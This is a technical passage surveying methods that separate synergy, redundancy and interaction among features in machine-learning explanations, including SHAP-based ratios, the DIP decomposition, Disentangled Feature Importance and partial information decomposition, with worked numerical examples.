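where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors align and is the same in both directions. Two features without synergy therefore always get equal redundancy, however unequal their information. Any difference in redundancy comes only from the difference in synergy.

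### The orthogonality correction

Without a correction, the method can report synergy between features that are merely redundant. Suppose a model predicts travel time from kilometres and miles. Write $t$ for a trip's predicted time and $m$ for the average. With conditional SHAP, knowing either distance gives the same expectation as knowing both, so $f_x$ is $t$ for every non-empty set. Each distance gets a SHAP value of $(t-m)/2$, and the interaction value is

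$$\tfrac12\,(t-t-t+m) = -\tfrac12\,(t-m).$$

When two features are perfect duplicates, their interaction vector is exactly the negative of each feature's SHAP vector. Projecting one vector onto the other therefore captures the feature's whole contribution, so $S_{ij}$ is 1 and the duplicates count as completely synergistic.

BCG X's *Release Notes* for FACET describe this problem, and version 1.1 of the library corrected it. The correction makes each interaction vector orthogonal to (at right angles to) the main-effect vectors of both features before the synergy is computed. Ittner and colleagues leave part of this step without a formal definition. A direct way to satisfy the condition is

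$$p'_{ij} = p_{ij} - \alpha\,p_{ii} - \beta\,p_{jj},$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ chosen so that $p'_{ij}$ is orthogonal to both $p_{ii}$ and $p_{jj}$. In the travel-time example, both main effects are $t-m$, so nothing remains of the interaction vector. The synergy is then zero and the redundancy 100 percent, as it should be.

The correction also matters for partly redundant features. For Model A in the town where big houses cluster in good locations, conditional SHAP without the correction gives location a synergy of 80 percent with size, and size a synergy of 41 percent with location. With the correction, both are zero. When features take more than two values, the correction can fail to remove all of an additive model's false interaction, because it removes only multiples of the two main-effect vectors and the false interaction can have a different shape.

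### The constructed example

Ittner and colleagues demonstrated the method on one constructed data set with 1,000 rows and five features, one of which duplicates another. For an interacting pair, the synergy was 1.00 in one direction and 0.79 in the other.

A synergy of 1.00 means that a feature's SHAP vector is a multiple of the interaction vector, so the feature contributes nothing outside that interaction. A synergy of 0.79 means that 21 percent of the other feature's squared length lies in other directions. A smaller model produces nearly the same pair of numbers. Let three independent coin flips take the values 1 and −1, and let

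$$F = 2x_1x_2 + x_1x_3.$$

SHAP splits each product equally between its two features, so the SHAP value of $x_2$ is $x_1x_2$, which is also the interaction value of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The synergy of $x_2$ with $x_1$ is therefore 1. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1x_2+\tfrac12x_1x_3$, because $x_1$ also interacts with $x_3$. The average square of this value is 1.25, of which 1 comes from the interaction with $x_2$, so the synergy of $x_1$ with $x_2$ is 0.80. Both synergies are correct, but an analyst who reads only one of them would misjudge how much the features depend on each other.

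An exact duplicate is the easiest kind of redundancy to recognize. If a model treats two copies alike, their SHAP vectors are identical, and whatever is not synergy must be redundancy. The example is therefore weak evidence about features that are correlated but not identical, which are much more common. The paper also does not say which SHAP variant the experiment used, although it defines SHAP with a conditional expectation. For duplicated features, the choice of variant can change the result completely.

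### Where the ratios mislead

#### Opposite relations look the same

The redundancy ratio depends on a squared cosine, so contributions that cancel each other raise it as much as contributions that duplicate each other. In Model A, marginal SHAP values are ±25 for location and ±50 for size, with no interaction. Suppose the correlation between the two vectors is 0.6 in a town where big houses cluster in good locations and −0.6 in a town where they cluster in bad locations. The redundancy is 36 percent in both towns. Measured by explained variance, however, the features are redundant in the first town and synergistic in the second.

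This can lead to bad decisions about which features to remove. Suppose a model computes savings as income minus spending, and the two have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. The S-R-I decomposition with marginal SHAP gives a redundancy of 81 percent, which seems to justify dropping one of them. But either feature alone explains only 5 percent of the variance in savings, because people with high incomes also spend more.

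#### The answer depends on the SHAP variant

Conditional SHAP does not fix the problem. These are the results for Model A in both towns, with the orthogonality correction:

| | Big houses mostly in good locations | Big houses mostly in bad locations |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus in explained variance, $v(1,2)-v(1)-v(2)$ | −2,625 | +375 |
| Redundancy ratio, marginal SHAP | 36% | 36% |
| Redundancy ratio, conditional SHAP | 5% | 25% |

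The conditional version gives the higher redundancy to the town where the features are synergistic. Conditional SHAP has already shared the overlapping credit between the two features, which changes both SHAP vectors, so the angle between the vectors no longer corresponds to the overlap in information.

#### Zero vectors

Projections onto a zero vector and ratios with a zero denominator are undefined. An additive model's interaction vector is always zero under marginal SHAP, so software has to set the synergy to zero by convention, which is harmless. The problem is more serious when a model ignores a feature. The travel-time model that uses only kilometres has a zero marginal SHAP vector for miles, so the method finds no redundancy even though the two distances are duplicates. It finds 100 percent redundancy for the model that averages the two distances, although both models make the same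 prediction for every real trip.

#### Redundancy spread over several features

The method compares features in pairs, so it can underestimate how replaceable a feature is. Suppose a model sums eleven features, of which ten are independent with equal variance and the eleventh is their total. The total is entirely replaceable, because the other ten determine it. But its SHAP vector correlates at about 0.32 with each of theirs, so its redundancy with each is only 10 percent.

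### Evidence from use

Outside the constructed example, most published material on S-R-I comes from the FACET project itself. BCG Gamma's main example is a random forest that predicts diabetes progression after a year. BCG Gamma reports that LDL cholesterol has 27 percent synergy with LTG, a blood measurement usually taken to be triglycerides, while LTG has at most about 1 percent synergy with any other feature, including LDL. LDL and total cholesterol have a redundancy of 38 percent both ways, and TCH, the ratio of total cholesterol to HDL, has a redundancy of 22 to 32 percent with each of LTG and HDL.

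BCG Gamma suggests exploring what happens if TCH and one of the two cholesterol measurements are removed. This is a sensible use of the method, as long as the analyst then retrains the model and compares its accuracy. The example omits this step, so it does not show whether the features identified from the ratios were in fact dispensable. The savings example shows why the check is necessary.

Version 1.1 of the software computed the ratios separately for each model in a cross-validation, which gave a standard deviation as well as an average. Version 2.0 inspects a single model, which BCG X reports is up to 50 times faster in many practical cases. Users now have to retrain the model and repeat the calculation themselves to find out how stable a ratio is. A talk at PyData (2022), a conference series for data analysts, presented version 2.0 as "SHAP vector projection".

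FACET's GitHub repository had 500 stars in May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The library therefore attracted interest, but this is not evidence that its ratios are accurate. Oh cites S-R-I as a closely related idea but does not include it in the comparisons.

### Other Shapley interaction indices

SHAP interaction values are one of several ways to divide a prediction among sets of features. *shapiq* (2024) presents a Python package that computes the main ones, including the Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. For models with only pairwise interactions, these methods differ mostly in how they report the same effects. They differ more substantially when three or more features interact.

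In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) use a parity test with three fair coins, in which the output is 1 if an odd number of coins show heads. Knowing one or two coins leaves the expected output at ½, and knowing all three makes it 0 or 1. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair +¼ or −¼, although no pair changes the expected output without the third coin. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give each pair zero.

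Those zeros require a separate term for the triple. If the indices stop at pairs, some terms are nonzero, because the terms must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, which is ±½. Shapley-Taylor gives each single feature its effect when nothing else is known, which is zero here, so the three pairs split the ±½ equally and get ±⅙ each. Faith-Shap instead chooses the single-feature and pairwise terms that best reproduce $f_x(T)$ over all sets $T$, which gives each pair ±¼ and each single feature ∓1/12.

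### Whether these indices separate redundancy

When absent features are treated marginally, none of these indices responds to redundancy in the data, because all are built from four-point differences of the model or higher-order versions of them. When absent features are treated conditionally, the indices respond to both redundancy and interaction but combine the two. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) describes the interaction term from game theory as synergy minus redundancy. For two features, each Shapley value is then the feature's unique contribution plus half the redundancy and half the synergy. An interaction term near zero can mean that synergy and redundancy are both absent or that they cancel.

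Enouen and Liu prove a related limit: neither SHAP values nor Faith-Shap can distinguish synergistic from redundant interactions. They do so for conditional SHAP, and use the covariance between an interaction term and the whole prediction to define the two. A positive covariance means synergy and a negative one redundancy. In the two-feature case, if the model is the best predictor,

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(F,\,f_{12}\big) = v(1,2)-v(1)-v(2),$$

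where $f_{12}$ is the conditional interaction term, twice the SHAP interaction value. This follows because the covariance of $F$ with $E[F\mid X_1]$ is $v(1)$, and likewise for $X_2$. For Model A, it gives the −2,625 and +375 in the table above, with the correct sign in both towns. The covariance keeps the sign that S-R-I squares away. It is still a net figure, as Enouen and Liu acknowledge, so synergy and redundancy can offset each other within it.

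Their real example of redundancy is less convincing. In data on forest cover, altitude and soil type are correlated, and both predict the species of tree. An additive model reached 72.4 percent accuracy, a neural network 80.4 percent, and an additive model with some interaction terms 82.2 percent. They treat this as evidence of a redundant interaction. The gap in accuracy shows that the additive model misses something, but redundancy alone would not cause that gap, since an additive model can fit redundant features well, as Model A does.

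As Oh's comparison of OR and AND showed, the sign of a marginal interaction value does not reveal substitution inside the model either. When Oh classified features by their own effects and the sign of their interaction values, the method got none of the substitution cases right, and none of the cases where an unmet condition switches a feature off. Adding the sign of the partner's own effect raised overall accuracy from about 50 percent to between 91 and 94 percent, because the partner pushes the prediction in the same direction as the feature in the OR case and in the opposite direction in the AND case.

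Aghilar and colleagues conclude that a single number per pair is not enough and propose three per feature. They measure how much revealing a feature reduces the prediction error for every possible set of other features already known. The unique part is the smallest reduction. The redundant part is the reduction when no other feature is known, minus the unique part. The synergistic part is the largest reduction, minus the reduction when no other feature is known. For the three coins, each coin's unique and redundant parts are 0 and its synergistic part is ½.

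In a simulation with eight continuous features, the estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true unique parts and 0.91 with the true pairwise synergies. There is no such figure for redundancy. The evidence for redundancy comes from a test on GPT-2, a language model, with ten attention heads (components that move information between words) as the features. Earlier research had found that some of the heads that copy names can replace each other. A caption describes heads with the same role as mostly redundant, but the accompanying table gives the name-copying heads more synergy (0.27) than redundancy (0.17).

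The method also replaces unknown features with background values instead of retraining the model. For the travel-time model that uses only the kilometres, revealing the miles never reduces the error, so all three parts are zero for the miles. An analyst who wants to know whether the miles could replace the kilometres has to fit a model that uses the miles.

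## Separating interaction from dependence in explained variance

The surplus $v(1,2)-v(1)-v(2)$ has the correct sign in both of Model A's towns, unlike the S-R-I ratios. But it combines the effect of interaction, which raises what two features explain together, with that of dependence, which usually lowers it. König and colleagues call the surplus the cooperative impact, and their method DIP ("disentangling interactions and dependencies") splits it into separate parts for interaction and dependence.

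The definition also covers two groups of features. If $J$ is one group and $\bar J$ contains all the other features, the cooperative impact is

$$\Psi(J,\bar J) = v(J\cup\bar J) - v(J) - v(\bar J)$$

Only cooperation between the groups counts. If latitude and longitude are both in $J$, their interaction is already part of $v(J)$.

### Strong effects that cancel

Without interaction or dependence, the cooperative impact is zero. The reverse does not hold, as König and colleagues show with the target

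$$Y = X_1+X_2+c\,X_1X_2,$$

where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\beta$. The number $c$ sets the strength of the interaction. Here

$$v(1,2) = 2+2\beta+c^2(1+\beta^2),\qquad v(1)=v(2)=(1+\beta)^2+2c^2\beta^2.$$

| | $c=0$, $\beta=0$ | $c=\sqrt6$, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ | 1 each | 5.25 each |
| $v(1,2)$ | 2 | 10.5 |
| Share each feature explains alone | 50% | 50% |
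| Cooperative impact | 0 | 0 |

The features in the first column neither interact nor depend on each other, while those in the second interact strongly and are strongly dependent. Each subset of features explains the same share of the target's variance in both columns, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from these shares.

Subtracting the formulas gives

$$\Psi = c^2(1-3\beta^2) - 2\beta(1+\beta).$$

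When the correlation is above about 0.58, the factor $1-3\beta^2$ is negative, so a stronger interaction lowers the cooperative impact. This happens because $X_1X_2$ is then close to both $X_1^2$ and $X_2^2$, so either feature alone can predict much of it, and $v(1)+v(2)$ counts that part twice.

Knowing how the features are distributed does not help either. König and colleagues constructed three more targets from the same two normal features with a correlation of 0.5. In all three, $X_1$ explains about 70 percent of the variance alone, $X_2$ about 30 percent, and the two together explain all of it. Each target is a weighted sum of the terms below. The table lists the weights and the share of the variance that is pure interaction:

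| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_1^2$ | $X_2^2$ | $X_1X_2$ | Pure interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.3 | −0.9 | −3.9 | 3.0 | 0 | 0% |
| −1.3 | −4.7 | 3.6 | −3.0 | 4.7 | 10% |
| 10.9 | 2.4 | −5.1 | −5.3 | 11.3 | 27% |

This is a problem for methods that label pairs of features from explained variance alone. In *iLOCO*, Little, Zheng and Allen (2025) add the LOCO scores of two features and subtract the explained variance lost by leaving out both. With only two features in the data, the result is exactly the cooperative impact. They interpret a strongly positive value as an important interaction and a strongly negative one as a pair of important but correlated features. In Model A's town with big houses mostly in bad locations, the value would be +375, although the price rule contains no interaction. For the target with $c=\sqrt6$, it would be zero. Little and colleagues justify their interpretation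 with a decomposition into uncorrelated terms, and their base simulations use ten independent features. Under those conditions, a positive value does indicate an interaction. They also provide confidence intervals that require few assumptions about the data, but even a narrow interval does not separate the effects of interaction and dependence.

*A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* proposes the L-score, which runs from −1 for synergy to +1 for redundancy. The algorithm adds features to a model in random orders and, for each pair, compares how much each feature lowers the error when added before the other and when added after it. For the target with $c=\sqrt6$, each feature lowers the error by 5.25 in either order, so the L-score would be zero, its value for independent contributions.

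### The decomposition

DIP needs one more ingredient than explained variance, which is the best additive predictor. For two features, let $f^*$ be the best predictor of all and $g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)$ the best one without an interaction. The difference between them is the pure interaction $h$:

$$f^* = g_1+g_2+h$$

For two groups of features, $g_1$ and $g_2$ may each contain any interactions within their own group. As with purification, neither feature alone can predict any part of $h$, and under mild conditions the split is unique.

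Because $h$ is uncorrelated with both one-feature effects, the variance of $f^*$ is

$$v(1,2) = \mathrm{Var}(g_1)+\mathrm{Var}(g_2)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1,g_2)+\mathrm{Var}(h).$$

The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $g_1+E[g_2\mid X_1]$, which is the feature's own effect plus whatever it reveals about the effect of $X_2$. Its variance is

$$v(1) = \mathrm{Var}(g_1)+\mathrm{Var}\big(E[g_2\mid X_1]\big)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1,g_2),$$

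and $v(2)$ has the same form. Subtracting both from $v(1,2)$ leaves

$$\Psi = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(h)}_{\text{interaction surplus}} - \Big[\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[g_1\mid X_2]\big)+\mathrm{Var}\big(E[g_2\mid X_1]\big)}_{\text{cross-predictability}}+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1,g_2)\Big].$$

The expression in square brackets is the dependence term, which is zero when the features are statistically independent.

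The interaction surplus is the variance that the best predictor explains and the best additive predictor does not. It can't be negative, so it never lowers the cooperative impact. Cross-predictability measures how much of each feature's effect the other feature could predict. It can't be negative either, but it is subtracted, so it can only lower the cooperative impact. The covariance is positive if the two effects tend to push the target in the same direction and negative if they tend to push it in opposite directions.

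For the target with $c=\sqrt6$, the interaction surplus is 2.7. The cross-predictability is 0.74 and twice the covariance is 1.96, so the dependence term is also 2.7 and the two cancel exactly. Each equals 26 percent of the target's variance. The term $\sqrt6X_1X_2$ has a variance of 7.5, but terms in $X_1^2$ and $X_2^2$ can explain 4.8 of it, which leaves the surplus of 2.7.

### How dependence can improve prediction

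Model A has no interaction, so its cooperative impact comes entirely from dependence:

| | Big houses mostly in good locations | Big houses mostly in bad locations |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction surplus | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-predictability | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| Twice the covariance | +1,500 | −1,500 |
| Cooperative impact | −2,625 | +375 |

The effects are ±50 for size and ±25 for location, and their correlation is 0.6 in one town and −0.6 in the other. Each feature predicts the other equally well in both towns, so the cross-predictability is the same and only the covariance differs.

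In the second town, a good location usually comes with a small house, so the two effects nearly cancel until we know the size.

A negative covariance produces a gain only if twice its size exceeds the cross-predictability. If 95 percent of the big houses were in bad locations and 95 percent of the small ones in good locations, the correlation would be −0.9. Twice the covariance would then be −2,250 and the cross-predictability 2,531, so the cooperative impact would be −281. Size and location would still push the price in opposite directions, but each would predict the other so well that the pair would be redundant.

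Statisticians who work with linear regression call such a gain "suppression" or "enhancement". König and colleagues extend the analysis to effects of any shape. In one of their examples, covered in a later section, attending a review session doesn't help predict exam scores unless we also know who did the homework.

Correlated features need not share any information about the target. König and colleagues show this with a pair of two-digit numbers that have the same first digit and independent last digits. The numbers have a correlation of 0.99. If the target is the sum of the last digits, the dependence term is still zero, because the target does not depend on the shared first digit.

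### Exam scores with and without an interaction

König and colleagues also give an exam example with two yes/no features: whether a student did the homework and whether they studied for at least ten hours. Half of the students did the homework, half studied for at least ten hours, and the two answers are the same for 75 percent of students. Each activity adds 4 points, so there is no interaction.

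Students who did the homework average 4 + 4 × 0.75 = 7 points, and the others average 1. With half of the students in each group, this difference explains a variance of 9, and studying also explains 9 alone. Together they explain 12, so the cooperative impact is −6. The dependence term accounts for all of it:

- Doing the homework raises the chance of having studied from 25 to 75 percent. This raises the expected points from studying by 2, which amounts to a variance of 1. The same holds in reverse, so the cross-predictability is 2.
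- The covariance between the two effects is 2, and it counts twice, which adds 4.

Now suppose that a student gets 8 points for doing at least one of the two activities, minus 1 point that everyone loses. This is an OR rule. Its best additive part is the previous rule, 4 points per activity:

| | Neither | One only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Points | −1 | 7 | 7 |
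| Additive part | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Pure interaction | −1 | +3 | −1 |

The interaction averages zero among students who did the homework (0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0) and in each of the other groups. Neither feature can therefore predict it alone, and each still explains 9. The variance of the interaction is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. Together the features now explain 15, and the cooperative impact is 3 − 6 = −3. That net figure looks like mild redundancy, but DIP shows that the redundancy is 6 and the interaction offsets half of it.

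Like H, the interaction surplus cannot be used to distinguish OR from AND. If students got 8 points only for doing both activities, the surplus would still be 3 and every other part of the decomposition would be the same.

### Estimating the parts and splitting a LOCO score

Nobody knows the best predictors for real data, so an analyst has to approximate them by training models. Besides the full model, DIP needs three:

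1. a model that uses only the first group of features;
2. a model that uses only the second group;
3. a model that uses both groups but cannot combine features from different groups.

The analyst then compares their mean squared errors on test data, since training errors would favour models that overfit. The interaction surplus is the third model's error minus the full model's. The explained variances give the cooperative impact, and subtracting this from the interaction surplus gives the dependence term. The paper's appendix subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. Twice the covariance comes directly from the two parts of the additive model, and the rest of the dependence term is the cross-predictability.

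In the OR example, perfect models would have an error of 0 with both features, 6 with either one alone, 3 with both but no interaction between them, and 15 with none. The interaction surplus is 3 − 0 = 3. The cooperative impact is 15 − 9 − 9 = −3, so the dependence term is 3 + 3 = 6.

The same models explain a LOCO score. By the definition of the cooperative impact,

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = v(j) + \text{interaction surplus} - \text{dependence term},$$

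where both terms refer to feature $j$ and all the others as a group. In the OR example, each feature's LOCO score of 6 is 9 for what it explains alone, plus 3, minus 6.

A low LOCO score can mean that a feature is useless or, as *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out, that other features already carry its information. DIP separates the two cases. For a column of random numbers, all three parts are zero. If a dataset has the same distance in both miles and kilometres, each column has a large standalone contribution, and an equally large deduction for dependence cancels it.

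Shapley effects, also called SAGE values, average the gain from adding a feature over all possible feature orders. DIP can split each gain and average the parts. *Hi-Fi*, which the next section covers, splits the largest LOCO score a feature can have into unique, redundant and synergistic contributions, according to *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (2025).

### Wine quality and house prices

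König and colleagues applied DIP to two public data sets using explainable boosting machines, which add up a learned curve for each feature and a learned surface for selected pairs. Users can specify which pairs may interact, so the same software can fit both the full model and the restricted one. The team evaluated the models with ten-fold cross-validation and divided all scores by the variance of the target. The LOCO analysis took about ten minutes per data set on a laptop.

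The wine data contain 6,496 wines with ten measurements of their chemistry and physical properties, and the target is a quality score from one to ten. Density and residual sugar had the highest LOCO scores, while citric acidity appeared irrelevant. The decomposition gave a different picture of two of them:

- Citric acidity is one of the best predictors of quality alone. Its LOCO score is low because the other features carry the same information. When the researchers repeated the analysis for pairs of features, they found that it shares most of its contribution with volatile acidity.
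- Residual sugar explains little alone, and its high score comes from cooperation with other features, mostly through dependence. It gains most when paired with density, chlorides or volatile acidity.

Simple correlations support the result for sugar and density. Sugar makes wine denser (0.55), and denser wines tend to score lower (−0.30), while sugar has almost no correlation with quality (−0.03). Among wines of similar density, however, sweeter wines score higher, with an average correlation of 0.17. Sugar raises quality directly but comes with a density that lowers it, much as a good location comes with a small house in Model A's second town. A linear regression with the three overall correlations would explain 9.0 percent of the variance from density alone, 0.1 percent from sugar alone and 11.6 percent from both. The result for sugar and density is the best-supported finding of the two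 applications because it does not depend on how well the boosting machines fit.

The housing data cover 20,433 districts in California, and the target is the median house price in 1990. Longitude and latitude had the highest LOCO scores, and most of each score came from interaction. Ocean proximity and income are useful predictors on their own but had low LOCO scores, because they share their contributions with the other features. An analyst who used LOCO to decide which features matter would have dismissed both.

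A separate analysis of SAGE values, using 100 random feature orders, led to similar conclusions about citric acidity, residual sugar, the coordinates and ocean proximity. It took about an hour and a half per data set. The Python package for the LOCO decomposition is publicly available, and its PyPI page, *DIP Decomposition Package (dipd)*, demonstrates it on three of the housing features.

### Where the decomposition can fail

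The derivation works because the variances of uncorrelated terms add up, so DIP applies only to squared error. For a classifier trained on log loss, the cooperative impact is instead a quantity from information theory. The next section explains how to split it into synergy and redundancy.

The interaction surplus is the difference between two models' errors, so it also includes the effect of any flaw in either model that has nothing to do with interaction. In a simulation by Tan and colleagues where the true function was additive, a neural network had an error of 0.14 and an additive model 0.02. Squaring and subtracting these would give a surplus of −0.019, although the true value is zero and a variance can't be negative. The surplus can also be too high if the additive model isn't flexible enough to fit a curved one-feature effect, because the full model may capture the curve and its advantage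 would look like interaction. Explainable boosting machines normally leave out interactions among three or more features, so the surplus would not include them.

Each decomposition applies to one division of the features. Splitting the LOCO score of latitude shows how much it cooperates with all the other features together, but does not identify longitude as the partner. Analysing pairs can identify the partner, but the results may change when other features enter the model. For residual sugar, interactions played a larger role in the pairs than in the LOCO score, because the other features could explain the same variation when they were included.

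Near-duplicate features cause two problems. The first is that little of an interaction between them remains as pure interaction. For normally distributed features with correlation $\beta$, the share of the variance of $X_1X_2$ that is pure interaction is

$$\left(\frac{1-\beta^2}{1+\beta^2}\right)^2,$$

which is 36 percent at a correlation of 0.5 but only 1 percent at 0.9. Errors in the fitted models could easily hide such a small surplus.

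The other problem is that the additive parts are no longer unique. The uniqueness proof requires every combination of feature values to be possible, and exact duplicates rule some of them out. Suppose a model predicts travel time from distance in both kilometres and miles. If the additive model assigns the whole effect to kilometres, the cross-predictability equals the full variance and the covariance is zero. If it divides the effect equally, the cross-predictability and twice the covariance are each half of the variance. The dependence term is the same in both cases, so the LOCO split remains valid, but its two components depend on how the effect is assigned. *Feature Importance* (2023) similarly concludes that, for a version of LOCO that corrects for correlation, the data do not determine the importance of perfectly correlated features, and any confidence interval would be infinitely long.

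### Disentangled Feature Importance

A feature that duplicates another may still deserve credit for carrying information about the target, depending on what the analyst wants to know. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that LOCO suits the choice of which features to keep, but not the question of which measurements carry the signal. For that purpose they propose a score (DFI) that they compute in three steps:

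1. Transform the features into new ones that are statistically independent, while changing them as little as possible. They use a mathematical technique called optimal transport.
2. Compute the importance of each new feature. Since the new features are independent, dependence cannot distort these scores.
3. Pass the importance back to the original features, according to how strongly each one varies with each new feature.

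One of their simulations uses the target $5X_1$ plus noise, with ten features, of which only $X_1$ and $X_2$ are correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, the formulas for this linear case give the following scores, where the variance to explain is 25:

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Explained alone | 25 | 16 |
| Interaction surplus | 0 | 0 |
| Dependence term (subtracted) | 16 | 16 |
| LOCO | 9 | 0 |
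| DFI | 17 | 8 |

DFI divides the full 25 between the two features and assigns 8 to $X_2$, which has no effect of its own. In the simulation with random forests and 2,000 rows, DFI also assigned importance to both features, while the LOCO score of $X_1$ shrank as the correlation rose.

When features are exact duplicates, LOCO gives each one a score of zero and DFI gives each one the full explained variance. Du and colleagues warn that a high DFI score does not mean a feature is indispensable, and they do not recommend the method for choosing a minimal set of features.

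DFI gives each feature one score, so unlike DIP it does not show how much of a feature's importance comes from interaction and how much from dependence. The second step counts the full variance of an interaction for every feature involved, so the scores of the new features can add up to more than the total explained variance. DFI is easier to compute when there are many features, because it does not require retraining the model without each one. Du and colleagues applied it to 611 HIV samples with 832 features in 14 groups to find which groups carry information about resistance to an antibody. The scores depend on the settings of the transformation in the first step, so Du and colleagues recommend reporting these settings and testing whether close rankings change with them.

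## Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Explained variance suits numeric targets. When the target is a category, such as a diagnosis, analysts usually turn to mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the target that comes from knowing a feature. Entropy measures the uncertainty in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),\qquad I(Y;X) = H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average entropy of $Y$ that remains once we know $X$.

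König and colleagues point out that the cooperative impact becomes an information quantity when log loss replaces squared error. With its sign reversed, that quantity is the co-information:

$$C = I(Y;X_1)+I(Y;X_2)-I(Y;X_1,X_2)$$

A positive value means net redundancy and a negative one net synergy. Some researchers use the opposite sign and call it interaction information.

If the features are two independent fair coins and the output is their AND, the output is 1 a quarter of the time and has an entropy of 0.811 bits. When the first coin shows 0, the output must be 0. When it shows 1, the output depends on the second coin, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so each coin alone provides 0.311 bits about the output. Together they provide all 0.811 bits, so the co-information is 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.811 = −0.189 bits.

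### Why the sign gives only a net balance

Two very different targets can both have zero co-information. The first is Model A's price when size and location are independent. Each of the four prices belongs to one kind of house, so the price has an entropy of 2 bits, of which size provides 1 and location the other. In the second example, both features contain the same coin flip $r$, and each also contains its own private coin flip. The target consists of $r$ and whether the two private flips match. Each feature alone reveals $r$, which is 1 bit, and the two together reveal both bits. All three mutual informations are the same as for Model A, where each feature provides a different bit, but here the features share one bit and provide the other only in combination.

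Williams and Beer (2010) show in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* that co-information is redundancy minus synergy, so equal amounts of the two cancel. With three features, the sign no longer shows which is larger. The three-feature version of interaction information is +1 bit both when the target is the parity of three coins, which is pure synergy, and when all three features copy the target, which is pure redundancy.

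Information and explained variance can also disagree about whether features are redundant or synergistic. In both of Model A's towns with dependent features, the price still identifies the kind of house. Size and location each provide 1 bit and together provide 1.72, so the co-information is +0.28 in both towns, which indicates net redundancy. By explained variance, the features are redundant in one town and synergistic in the other. Mutual information ignores how far apart the prices are, so it cannot reflect that the two effects offset each other in the second town. If large random influences made the four prices hard to tell apart, the two measures would agree again.

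### Four parts and three equations

To separate what the co-information combines, Williams and Beer introduced partial information decomposition. It divides the information that two features provide about a target into four parts: the redundant part, which either feature provides, a unique part for each feature, and the synergistic part, which only the pair provides. The parts must satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
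I(Y;X_1) &= \text{Un}_1+\text{Red}\\
I(Y;X_2) &= \text{Un}_2+\text{Red}\\
I(Y;X_1,X_2) &= \text{Un}_1+\text{Un}_2+\text{Red}+\text{Syn}
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the third equation from the sum of the first two gives $\text{Red}-\text{Syn}=C$. But three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so researchers must define one of the parts separately, and they usually choose redundancy.

Williams and Beer's own definition, $I_{\min}$, looks at each outcome of the target separately. It computes how much each feature tells us about that outcome, takes the smaller amount, and averages over the outcomes:

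$$I_{\min} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min_i\, I(Y{=}y;X_i),\qquad I(Y{=}y;X_i)=\sum_x p(x\mid y)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

In AND, the two coins are interchangeable and provide the same amount of information about each outcome. The redundancy is therefore all the information one coin provides, 0.311 bits. That leaves no unique information, and the synergy is 0.311 + 0.189 = 0.5 bits.

### Why the definitions disagree

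When the features in Model A are independent, knowing the size doubles the probability of the actual price from a quarter to a half, which is 1 bit of information for every price. Knowing the location does the same. $I_{\min}$ therefore gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information for either feature. This is odd because the features are independent and the price rule is additive.

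*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues on such grounds that $I_{\min}$ does not capture redundancy satisfactorily. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) summarise the objection in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, saying that $I_{\min}$ checks whether two features provide the same amount of information, not whether they provide the same information. As a remedy, the 2012 paper proposes the identity property, which requires that if the target is a copy of both features, their redundancy equals the mutual information between them. For Model A with independent features, the redundancy must therefore be zero.

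Other researchers reject this property. If a target has four equally likely values, renaming them A, B, C and D changes nothing statistically. The new labels do not divide the target into a location half and a size half, and each feature narrows the four possibilities to two. These researchers argue that the intuition that the features share nothing comes from knowing how the price arises, which a purely statistical measure should not use. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and find no consensus.

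Some of these measures allow negative parts, which their inventors interpret as misinformation. Others abandon the scheme. Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, object that it assigns a feature the same unique information before and after we have seen the other one. In AND, the first coin we look at provides 0.311 bits and the second 0.5. They keep these two amounts separate. They count as redundant only what two observers, each seeing one feature, would know in common, and as synergistic only what goes beyond combining each feature's own predictions. Under these definitions, AND has neither redundancy nor synergy, because the two predictions together reveal the output. Their framework also covers variance.

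### Three or more features

The number of parts grows quickly with the number of features, because information can be redundant between one feature and a pair of others, or between two pairs. Three features give 18 parts, four give 166 and eight give more than $5\times10^{22}$.

Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved that a widely used two-feature decomposition has no extension to more features in which every part is nonnegative. In their counterexample, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent coin flips, $x_3$ records whether they differ, and the target consists of all three. Any two features determine the third, so the target holds 2 bits and is equivalent to a copy of any two features. Every pair of features is independent, so the identity property makes the redundancy of every pair zero. But the other two features together reveal each feature's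 bit, so the decomposition has a 1-bit part for what $x_1$ shares with the pair $(x_2,x_3)$, and likewise for $x_2$ and $x_3$. These parts add up to 3 bits, although the target has only 2, so some other part must be negative.

No method for decomposing the information from three or more features can satisfy the identity property, keep every part nonnegative, and meet all of Williams and Beer's basic conditions.

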